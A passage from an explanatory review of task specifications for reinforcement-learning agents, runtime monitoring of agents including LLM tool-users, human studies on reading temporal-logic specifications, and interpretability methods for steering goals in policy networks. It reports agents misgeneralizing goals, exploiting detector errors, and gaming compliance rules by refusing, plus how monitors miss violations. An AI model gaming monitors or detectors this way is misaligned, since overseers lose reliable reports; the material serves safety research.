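DeepLTL averages 87% on the four reused LetterWorld formulas, compared with about 99% in Jackermeier and Abate's own tests, so the exact figures depend on how each team ran the agents. Almost none of its LetterWorld failures were violations. The agent mostly ran out of time, which looks more like getting stuck than pursuing some other goal.

Prohibitions mattered more on tasks without an end, which Guo and colleagues ran for ten times the length of a training episode. On two ZoneEnv tasks that required the robot to keep visiting certain zones and never enter others, DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 38% and 39% of runs, compared with 3% and 7% for GenZ-LTL.

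### The dispute over looking ahead

Guo and colleagues call their method "myopic" because its policy gets no information about what comes after the current subgoal. Abate and colleagues built a small grid world in which this matters. An agent has to pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Two rooms contain parcels, but only one has the hammer and only the other has the wrench. The agent enters each room on a one-way conveyor belt, so it can't go back. A policy that receives only "reach a parcel" has no basis for choosing a room, so it can succeed at most half the time. Abate and colleagues' method, SemLTL, learned to choose the right room, but a version without its look-ahead feature stayed at 50% success.

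Giuri and colleagues found the same weakness in a more complex world. They changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. A robot that has to visit both must therefore go to green first, although the formula allows either order. On three formulas that involve this ordering constraint, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49% to 65% of runs, DeepLTL in 78% to 89%, and StructLTL, their own method, in 92% to 94%. On the other five formulas, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL did about equally well. When GenZ-LTL succeeded, it needed fewer steps than StructLTL on all eight formulas.

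These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. In the original LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, no way of completing one step makes a later step impossible, so a short-sighted agent loses at most some time, while longer lists give DeepLTL an unfamiliar input. Giving the agent one subgoal at a time is therefore a good choice unless a poor route can leave it unable to finish, for example because a door locks or supplies run out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a solution for this reason, and suggest trying other sequences of subgoals if the agent can start again.

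Looking ahead makes the agent's behavior somewhat harder to predict. GenZ-LTL's policy receives a single subgoal and its prohibitions, and an observer can see both. StructLTL's policy also receives the later steps, and they change how it carries out the current one. It succeeded in 95% of runs on the task "reach purple or red, then green", where the agent had to go to red first because purple makes green disappear. Someone who read only the current step would expect the agent to go to whichever of the two zones was closer. To predict its route, they would have to read the whole list of steps and know how purple affects green.

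### Combinations of events

Lists of events get long because several propositions can be true at once. Four propositions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have 16 combinations, and an arrow in the automaton may fire for four of them: *a* alone, *a* with *b*, *a* with *d*, and *a* with both *b* and *d*. DeepLTL gives the policy all four as separate items. Giuri and colleagues replace them with the condition "*a* and not *c*", which is also easier for a person to read. With conditions like this as input, a policy that has learned to achieve *a* and *b* separately may be able to achieve both together.

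Giuri and colleagues first tested this on a chessboard. The agent is a white king, and the proposition "queen" is true on any square the black queen occupies or attacks. The new conditions helped on most tasks, but success rates fell for every method as the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five. On one of the harder sets of tasks, the agent with the new conditions succeeded in 74% of runs, compared with 67% for DeepLTL.

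A later experiment with StructLTL tested new combinations more directly. Giuri and colleagues trained agents in a simulated warehouse on conditions that joined at most two propositions, such as carrying a crate while in region A, then tested them on tasks that joined three, such as carrying both a crate and a vase in region A. On three such tasks, StructLTL succeeded in 95% to 97% of runs and DeepLTL in 70% to 78%. Three more tasks also required the agent to put both objects down in the same place. On those, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 96% of runs and DeepLTL in at most 12%. GenZ-LTL could not use its simplified observations in the warehouse, and without them it succeeded in 45% to 77% of runs across the six tasks.

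### Automaton states with readable labels

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list every path before the agent can act. SemLTL avoids this by using a translation that labels each automaton state with a formula for the remaining task, and it builds a state only when the agent reaches it.

The policy receives a summary of the label as a list of numbers. One of them measures how much an event would help. Take the task "eventually red, and eventually always yellow". The software treats each of its two parts as either true or false. Only one of the four combinations satisfies the task, so the formula scores 0.25. Visiting red leaves only the yellow part, which scores 0.5, so the number for "red" is +0.25. Other numbers indicate which events will matter afterwards, which provides the look-ahead that the conveyor task requires. The score is only a rough guide, since "eventually red and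 never red" also scores 0.25 even though it is impossible.

Abate and colleagues compared the methods on families of large tasks. On one LetterWorld family, whose automata averaged 1,072 states, DeepLTL failed to produce an action within ten minutes. SemLTL built about seven states per run and succeeded in 91% of runs, while LTL2Action succeeded in 12%. In a version of ZoneEnv with eight colours, SemLTL's success rate on the corresponding family fell to 79%. DeepLTL did as well or slightly better on finite tasks small enough for its full search.

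The labels could also help a person inspect the agent. A diagram with 1,072 states is too large to read, but an observer could follow the seven states that a run visits, each labelled with a formula for what the agent still has to do. Abate and colleagues did not test whether people understand these labels, and some are likely to be long. The labels also describe the task more fully than the numerical summary that the policy receives. If two different formulas had the same summary, the policy would treat them as the same task.

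### Machines written by a foundation model

In all these methods, a person still has to write the formula. ARM-FM, a method from October 2025, instead uses a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) to write a reward machine from a description in ordinary language. Each machine state also has an embedding based on language, which the policy receives as input. States with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the policy can carry out some new tasks without further training.

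Software can verify that a generated machine is well formed and that the agent can reach its final state, but neither check would reveal that the model had left out the plants. A policy that follows any specification will follow a faulty one too, and Guo and colleagues warn that poorly constructed specifications may lead to unsafe behaviour. With language embeddings, the policy's input and its reward can also describe different subgoals, for example if the text for a state mentions coffee but its arrow fires on mail. To catch this, a person checking the machine would have to compare the text with the arrows.

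### What success on new formulas can establish

An agent that satisfies hundreds of new formulas seems to have the goals that the formulas specify. Training on many tasks removes some wrong goals. The CoinRun agent could run right in every level because every level had the same task. In LetterWorld, the same grid may require a different route for each instruction, so a policy that ignores the instruction earns very little reward. Training also discourages fixed preferences, since an agent that always preferred blue would keep losing reward in episodes where blue is forbidden rather than the target.

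Training on more formulas cannot rule out some other wrong goals. If the coffee machine stands in the north-west corner of every training office, the labels "coffee" and "corner" always agree, like "coin" and "end" in CoinRun. Swapping them changes no reward in any formula, so ten thousand formulas give no more evidence than one about which the agent has learned. An agent that reads "coffee" as "corner" will also succeed on every new formula, as long as the machine stays in that corner.

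FlatWorld is a real example of this. Guo and colleagues point out that its layout never changes and the agent observes only its own coordinates. The policy cannot detect colours, so its version of "red" can only be a set of places. DeepLTL nevertheless succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on five complex formulas there. If somebody moved the red region, the agent could not tell from its observations. The warehouse has a milder form of the problem. Its crates and vases move between episodes but its three regions do not, so the tests would not reveal whether a policy had learned to recognise a region or had only learned its location.

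Agents in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv cannot rely on going to fixed places, because the layouts change in every episode. This comes from the random layouts, not the task automata, so an agent trained on a scalar reward could also benefit from them.

Guo and colleagues also varied the size and number of zones in ZoneEnv, which had been constant in training. Zones ranged from half to one and a half times the usual radius, and there were one to five per colour instead of two. Every method did worse as the zones became larger or more numerous, and GenZ-LTL remained the most successful. Larger zones make the task harder because they leave less room to get around the forbidden ones, which could explain the drop in success. The experiment also did not test whether the policies had learned to pursue a target or something that had always accompanied it.

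A small change to ZoneEnv would show whether a robot that satisfies new formulas has also learned the right subgoals. An experimenter could put a lamp, which no formula mentions, beside every blue zone during training and then move the lamps elsewhere. If the robot went to the lamps when told to reach blue, it would have learned the wrong subgoal, even if it had satisfied many new formulas before. Familiar formulas would be enough for this test, while testing new formulas without moving the lamps would not reveal the fault.

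## Auditing an agent against its specification

The lamp experiment would test an agent before anyone relies on it, while auditing can continue for as long as the agent is in use. Auditing involves two checks. A program can do the monitoring, which compares the agent's recorded events with its automaton, but a person has to do the validation, which compares the automaton with what the designer meant. An agent that passes monitoring on every run can still do the wrong thing if the automaton is wrong.

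### Running the automaton beside the agent

Computer scientists call this kind of monitoring runtime verification. A monitor for the delivery task is a small program that stores the current machine state, receives the propositions for each step and follows the matching arrow. It never examines the policy network, so it works just as well on an agent trained with a scalar reward, provided someone supplies the automaton and the detectors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes runtime verification as a complement to proving a whole system correct in advance, which is currently impractical for systems containing a large language model.

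Here is a short run through the delivery automaton, with what really happened next to what the log contains:

| Step | What the agent did | Recorded propositions | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walked through the office | office | Needs coffee |
| 2 | Shoved a colleague aside | none | Needs coffee |
| 3 | Reached the coffee machine | coffee | Has coffee |
| 4 | Broke a plant, which the detector missed | none | Has coffee |
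| 5 | Reached the office | office | Delivered |

The monitor receives only the third column. It correctly ignores the first visit to the office, because the agent had no coffee yet, and reports a successful delivery at step 5. If the detector had registered the broken plant, the machine would have moved to "failed" at step 4 and the run would have ended there.

The two faults in this run need different fixes. A better plant detector would catch the broken plant, but catching the shove would require a new proposition about colleagues, with its own detector and transitions in the automaton.

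A monitor may also be unable to reach a verdict while the run continues. It can detect a violation of "always avoid plants" at any step, but it can't confirm that the agent has satisfied the rule until the run ends. For "eventually reach the coffee machine", it can confirm success as soon as the agent arrives, but it can't detect a violation at any step before then. If an agent stands in an empty north-west corner where the coffee machine used to be, the monitor keeps reporting "needs coffee" and never reports a violation of the delivery task. To make this a violation, the designer has to add a deadline, such as reaching a coffee machine within 50 steps.

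### What a clean log leaves open

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without a violation and the detectors make no mistakes. If the agent's true violation rate were 0.3% per run, the chance of seeing no violations would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the violation rate is below 0.3%, but only for offices like the ones in those runs.

People who watch recorded runs have trouble extrapolating from them too. In a study from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched an agent that normally started in the top-left room of a small grid world. They then had to choose, from several options, how it would behave if it started in the top-right room. Participants who had watched randomly selected runs were right 4% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had watched the agent act in more varied,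 unfamiliar states. On the simpler question of whether the agent would succeed from a new state, the two groups scored 63% and 69% respectively. Each group had only ten members.

Monitoring can also add little when it uses the same automaton and detectors as training. In the delivery task, the machine enters "delivered" exactly when the agent earns its reward of 1, so monitoring the agent in its training offices would only repeat the reward record, including any detector errors the agent has learned to exploit. An audit adds more if it uses separate detectors, unfamiliar offices, or rules that were not part of the reward.

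### Monitors for language-model agents

Much of the monitoring research from 2025 and 2026 concerns agents built on large language models, which act by calling tools such as a file search or an email program. Each call is already a discrete event, so it can be logged without a camera.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules for such agents in an extension of LTL. In one example, two runs give the same answer to a question about some code. In the first run the agent searches and reads the files, and in the second it answers from memory. A rule requiring a search before the answer distinguishes these runs, while a check of the final answer would not. This is an advantage of monitoring, because an agent that answers from memory will fail once the files change.

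An agent can follow the rules without getting the right result, and vice versa. Elkoussy and Perez scored seven models on tasks with a fixed procedure, giving each rule a weight. Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance score of 0.87 but answered only 43% of the tasks correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% correctly with a compliance score of 0.74.

An agent can satisfy some rules by doing nothing. One rule required every file name, number or identifier in the agent's answer to appear in the output of some tool. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When the experimenters told the models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, most of the improvement in the larger models came from refusals. Similarly, an office agent that never moves would satisfy "never step on a plant", so the delivery formula also needs its "eventually" clause.

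A monitor can also intervene. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that prevents a model from producing any action that would break a rule, and reports 100% conformance on several benchmarks. Users often want enforcement, but it makes the log less informative about the agent. Unless the log includes blocked attempts, an agent that tries to step on every plant looks the same as one that avoids them. Enforcement can also backfire. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking a forbidden call with a warning improved compliance in five of seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst of their three settings for four of the seven.

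In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked runs that other researchers had recorded against five general rules, such as "no deletion without earlier approval". On the main collection, the monitor raised an alarm in 70.1% of the runs where an attack on the agent had succeeded, but also in 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). Those recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor treated every deletion as a violation. On banking tasks, where moving money is routine, 79.2% of ordinary runs set off an alarm. The logic could express the right rule, so the main limitation was the log, which lacked the events that the rule depended on.

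Labelling errors can occur even when the events are lines of text, as they did for Kekatos and colleagues. Their software identified approvals by searching for certain strings of letters, including "ack", which also occurs in the names of tools for the chat program Slack. After they corrected this and a similar mistake, detection rose from 61.6% to its final 70.1%, and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

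Some requirements can't be expressed in the usual logics. According to *SoK*, basic past-time LTL can't express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window, because it can't calculate a rate. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that depends on whether one place lies inside another, through any number of intermediate places, where these relations may change during the run. Even temporal logic that can refer to individual objects can't express such rules in general, so the proposed framework checks them with a separate monitor.

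All of these systems take the written rules as given. Elkoussy and Perez warn that a high compliance score does not make a harmful procedure safe.

### Judging plans for capture the flag

Validation therefore depends on whether people can tell what a specification allows. Siu and colleagues tested this most directly in a capture-the-flag experiment, in which 62 adults were right 45% of the time on average.

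Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case showed the starting positions on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that attaches time windows to "always" and "eventually" and can compare numbers such as coordinates. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. Participants chose between three answers:

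- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants first learned the rules of the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned 67 cents for each correct judgement.

Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so people got some information from the specifications.

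Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a losing plan, and this second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all plans. Checking a robot's rules this way is dangerous because people will tend to approve faulty ones.

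People preferred the English text to the raw formula and the decision tree, but they were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Accuracy fell slightly as formulas became longer and more deeply nested, but neither effect was significant.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. An organisation that hires an expert to review a specification therefore can't use the expert's confidence to judge whether the review is correct.

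A literature survey by Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, none of which had tested them on outsiders. Three of the papers cited social-science research in support of their approach, but none built that research into its method. Because the survey covered temporal logic, it leaves out most of the work on reward machines.

### Making people show their work

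Participants may have scored low because they did not think hard enough about what each specification allowed. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy from education research, active learning, in which people learn by doing something with the material.

They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers, while the other two groups first had to draw routes on the grid. They had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, a monitor checked each route against the specification and rejected the ones that broke it.

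| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so all three groups did better than chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing routes took nearly twice as long and brought no clear benefit. These averages leave out eight people who gave up. An accuracy of 65% is not much better than the 45% in the earlier study, because that study offered three answers instead of two.

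The routes help explain why the exercise failed. In the group without feedback, 34% of routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so many people had misunderstood the rules at a basic level. But understanding the rules was not enough, because when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were *more* likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found three routes that worked and concluded that every route would. Someone who watches an office agent complete a thousand runs without a violation could easily make the same mistake.

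One participant's better strategy was to imagine that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught. If the rules prevented that, the participant only had to check whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. An auditor should read a delivery table the same way, by asking what the worst agent that satisfies it would do.

Hurley and colleagues did not find the earlier bias towards accepting specifications. Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid, so the bias may depend on how experimenters set up the task. They note that participants had only one session, whereas most successful studies of active learning last a semester or more. Few participants were experts, and the setting was abstract. A warehouse manager reading rules about a warehouse might do better, but nobody has tested this with these methods.

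### "Always" and "until"

People make specific, predictable mistakes with plain LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these mistakes after a robot-planning talk whose short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Their surveys asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later repeated the exercise with other groups, including attendees of a research symposium on LTL for runs that end. The last two rows of the table come from the later study.

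| Group | Errors when reading a formula | Errors when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later logic course | 24% | 47% |
| 24 students new to LTL, after one lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 24 respondents from the symposium | 20% | 34% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little, but even specialists got about a third of their written formulas wrong.

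The most common writing error in the original surveys was to leave out an "always". In the delivery task, this could produce

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬plant

An LTL formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first step. Written this way, a rule against standing on plants forbids the agent from standing on one at the start but allows it to trample every plant after that. A monitor built from the formula would check it correctly and still not report the later trampling as a violation.

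The most common misreading concerned "until". The formula ¬plant U coffee requires the agent to reach the coffee machine eventually. Many people think it only forbids plants before the agent reaches the machine, so that an agent standing still forever would satisfy it. Half of the students in the first logic course in the table made this error on the reading questions, as did 9 of the 11 in the later course and two of the researchers. Some people also think "red until green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on, which it doesn't. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Eventually, Understanding* to introduce a tutoring program based on such misconceptions.

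Another mistake is easy to make with tasks that end, as deliveries do. In a run that never ends, "Always, at the next step, red" requires the light to be red from the second step on. No run that ends can satisfy it, because the last step has no next step.

A diagram might make some of these errors easier to spot. An automaton drawn from the faulty delivery formula would have no arrow from "has coffee" to "failed", and a reader who expected one could notice that it was missing. This is a plausible reason to show people the automaton as well as the formula, although none of these studies tested it.

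### State diagrams and easier questions

Supporters of task automata can fairly reply that these studies tested something different. The specifications were much longer than the correct delivery formula, which has nine symbols, not counting parentheses, while those in the second study had 43 to 97. Participants also had to decide whether *every* permitted plan would win. Someone inspecting a reward machine may only want to know what the agent has to do next, which requires reading one row of the table.

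The closest evidence on state machines supports this reply, with some qualifications. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson gave 12 graduate students in computer science and aeronautics several descriptions of real aerospace systems, a week after a short introduction to state machines. The students had to find a given transition, explain what a line meant, work out what the system would do in a given situation, and change the specification. In the comparison of diagrams, tables and text for presenting the whole machine, the students consistently answered well, and 11 of the 12 found either the diagram or the table easiest to use. For complicated conditions on transitions, most preferred tables, and seven ranked logical formulas last.

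The students did worse when the machines had more structure. All 12 thought that hierarchical machines, in which one state contains a smaller machine, were easier to read than flat ones, but half misread them without realising it, making errors they did not make with equivalent flat machines. This matters for task automata because hierarchy is an obvious way to shorten a diagram that has grown too large. When a machine included signals that one part sends to the others, 11 of the 12 could not edit the specification correctly. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and a sample of 12 students is too small to establish how well people in general read such machines.

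No published study seems to have tested whether people can read a reward machine. *ReShap* (2026) describes an experiment on the easier kind of question. In it, 50 people see situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and must infer which action the tree selects. Researchers could run the same experiment with a delivery table and ask for the next subgoal. I expect most people would answer correctly for a machine with two working stages.

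An audit, however, has to answer the harder question. Each row of the delivery table is easy to read, but the table also allows an agent to carry the coffee around the building for an hour before going to the office. To notice this, a reader has to think through whole runs and see that a rule is missing. The capture-the-flag participants failed at the same kind of task when they overlooked the losing plans.

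Software can do part of the audit. If the designer writes down that coffee must arrive within 50 steps of leaving the machine, a program can check whether the automaton guarantees it. The conditions for winning capture the flag were also precise enough to compute the right answers. Hurley and colleagues used those conditions to stand in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "complete the task safely". People are needed mainly for intentions of that kind.

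Both research teams therefore suggest giving reviewers more than the specification. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs alongside it, or asking people to choose the valid specification from several. Hurley and colleagues propose using software to search for edge cases, which are runs that only just satisfy the rules. For the delivery task, the software could show a run in which the agent picks up the coffee, circles the building a hundred times and then delivers it. A designer would probably see that the automaton needs a deadline. But the software can build its examples only from coffee, offices and plants, so none of them would show the agent shoving a colleague.

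## Finding and steering goals inside opaque networks

An agent trained on a plain scalar reward has no written task to read or edit, but researchers can examine its trained network. They can record the network's activations (the numbers its units output) for any input, and overwrite some of them to see how the agent's behaviour changes. These methods examine what the network has learned, which a task automaton does not show.

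### The cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Its network has 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the top right corner and sometimes to the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the corner and the cheese fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

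A simple statistical model predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the cheese to the corner, the fork to the cheese in steps, and the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although it doesn't affect the reward. The mouse therefore seems to have two goals, and it is more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese looks close.

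To find where the network represents the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through. Its activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 numbers laid out like the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, the high values in 11 channels moved with it.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so Mini and colleagues tested the 11 channels' effect by replacing their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Over 200 mazes, it changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position,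 but they also carry some other information.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by changing one of 32,768 activations. They set an activation in a cheese-tracking channel to 5.5, and the mouse walked towards the matching part of the maze, sometimes passing the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the mouse's average probability of making the right move at each step of the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest to target. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so other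 parts of the network must also track cheese.

The second method uses a "cheese vector", which the researchers compute with the mouse at its starting square:

cheese vector = activations with the cheese − activations in the same maze without it

They then added this vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the layer's activations at every step, so α = −1 subtracts it. They computed a similar "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a path to the extreme top right corner with the original maze. They tested both vectors at the forks of 100 mazes.

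| Edit | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to go towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on cheese-seeking |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse is more likely to go towards the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No reduction in corner-seeking |

A designer trying to repair this mouse would add the cheese vector or subtract the top-right vector, but neither edit helped. The two edits that worked made the mouse worse at its intended task.

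The vectors also differ in how well they work in other mazes. Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. They concluded that subtracting the vector usually hides the cheese at that location from the network, rather than weakening a general desire for cheese. In a few mazes, subtracting it did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes, perhaps because the corner never moves. These findings come from examples, not a systematic count.

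### A network that may not represent the coin

The mouse had to detect the cheese in training because the cheese's exact position varied. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the wall, so an agent could succeed without detecting the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the CoinRun agent's network does not represent the coin at all.

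Researchers gave a misgeneralizing agent access to an expert and trained two programs to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game image and the other the agent's internal activations. The program with the image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program with the activations called the expert less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often were. This evidence is indirect, because the activations might contain information about the coin that the program did not learn to use.

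If the network has no representation of the coin, editing activations can't make the agent seek coins, and the designer has to train the network further. The maze agents fit this explanation. Mice trained with cheese only in the top right square, or only in the top right 2 by 2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the top right region.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

An agent's plan can reveal which subgoal it will pursue next. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers and runs its computation three times, called ticks, before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

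Bush and colleagues read these numbers with linear probes, the same kind of simple classifier that Allchin used. They asked two questions about each square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will it next push a box off it? Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". If *g* is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe gives each answer *k* a score,

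score of *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

and selects the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the weights *w*ₖ on 3,000 games, using the agent's later moves as the correct answers. In new games, these probes did much better than probes that received only the picture of the board, so the network itself must have done much of the work of predicting the moves.

The probes' outputs for a whole board form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When they made the agent wait for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted what it later did more accurately.

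They then tested whether the agent uses the plan, on levels with a short and a long route where the agent normally takes the short one. To change its plan, they added the vector *w*ₖ for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each percentage in the table is for 200 levels, averaged over five sets of probes.

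| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the agent's route but not its goal, since the agent still had to put every box on a target to succeed.

### A learned value that differs from the reward

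Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another Sokoban network of the same design and found they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59, high values mark the squares where the agent or a box will move in a particular direction. They could not find a clear meaning for 21 others.

Editing these channels also steered the agent more reliably than editing with probes like those in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). When the researchers tried to make the agent take a different move from the one it had chosen, edits to the channels for box movement succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also use channels that correlate with the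 plan but don't influence the agent. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without accurately identifying its cause.

They also found a difference between the reward and what the network had learned. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route earns more. But the channels that hold the plan do not represent a route's length. The network extends its routes by a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first, and the agent takes it. The researchers could make the agent take the longer of two routes by exploiting this mechanism. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but neither the reward function nor the agent's success in ordinary levels would have revealed it.

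### Steering vectors that miss the decision

Some later steering methods need only examples of the behaviour a designer wants, but they can fail on very simple tasks. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained small networks to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make them prefer the upper one. Without steering, the agents took the upper route 43% of the time. A standard method subtracts the average activations in lower-route runs from the average in upper-route runs and adds the difference to the network. With this method, the agents took the upper route 41% of the time. Two other established methods reached 45% and 49%.

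The standard method fails because the agent chooses its route at a single square, where its observation is the same in both kinds of run. Its activations *h* there are therefore also the same, and their difference is *h* − *h* = 0. Differences appear only once the agent is on one route or the other, so they reflect the result of the decision and do not control it.

Poupart and colleagues instead calculate how a change in the activations would affect the probability of each action the agent took. For runs by the agent itself, their steering vector is

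*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) · ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *o*)

where *G* is the score that followed the action under the new preference, *b* is a typical score, and π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. The symbol ∇ₕ stands for the direction in which changing the activations would raise that probability fastest. Adding this vector raised the share of upper-route runs to 82%, and one example of each route was enough to compute it. Ordinary retraining reached 86%. The new method is itself a small amount of reinforcement learning, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged, so a designer can remove the vector later.

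The cheese vector avoids a zero difference because it compares an image with cheese to one without. But this approach requires removing an object from the image, so it doesn't work for a preference for the upper route.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examined agents that receive their goal as an input. The researchers changed an agent's internal representation of one patch of floor to match its representation of the goal. The agent then often detoured through the patch, even in runs where it went on to reach the real goal.

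### Extracting a state machine from a network

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned this memory into a finite-state machine that people could read. Unlike Shehab and colleagues' method, theirs uses the network's internal activity:

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
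2. Train two small networks to compress these records into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert the two networks into the agent, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code. If its score drops, train it further to imitate the original agent.
4. Run the modified agent, treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct observation code as a symbol, and list the transitions.
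5. Merge states that are interchangeable, which gives the smallest equivalent machine.

On one family of artificial tasks, the method recovered the known correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. Koul and colleagues then applied it to agents that play Atari games. For Pong, it reduced a machine with 373 states and 372 symbols to one with 3 states and 10 symbols that still got a perfect score. The machine for Freeway had a single state, in which the agent always moves up. The machine for Bowling had only one observation symbol, so the agent was ignoring the screen and playing a fixed sequence of moves, which a person watching it play would not easily notice.

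The extracted machine can also behave differently from the original agent. In Breakout, the agent scored 773 but the machine scored at most 423, because it did not press the button needed to continue after clearing the first board. Someone who read this machine would wrongly conclude that the original agent gets stuck there.

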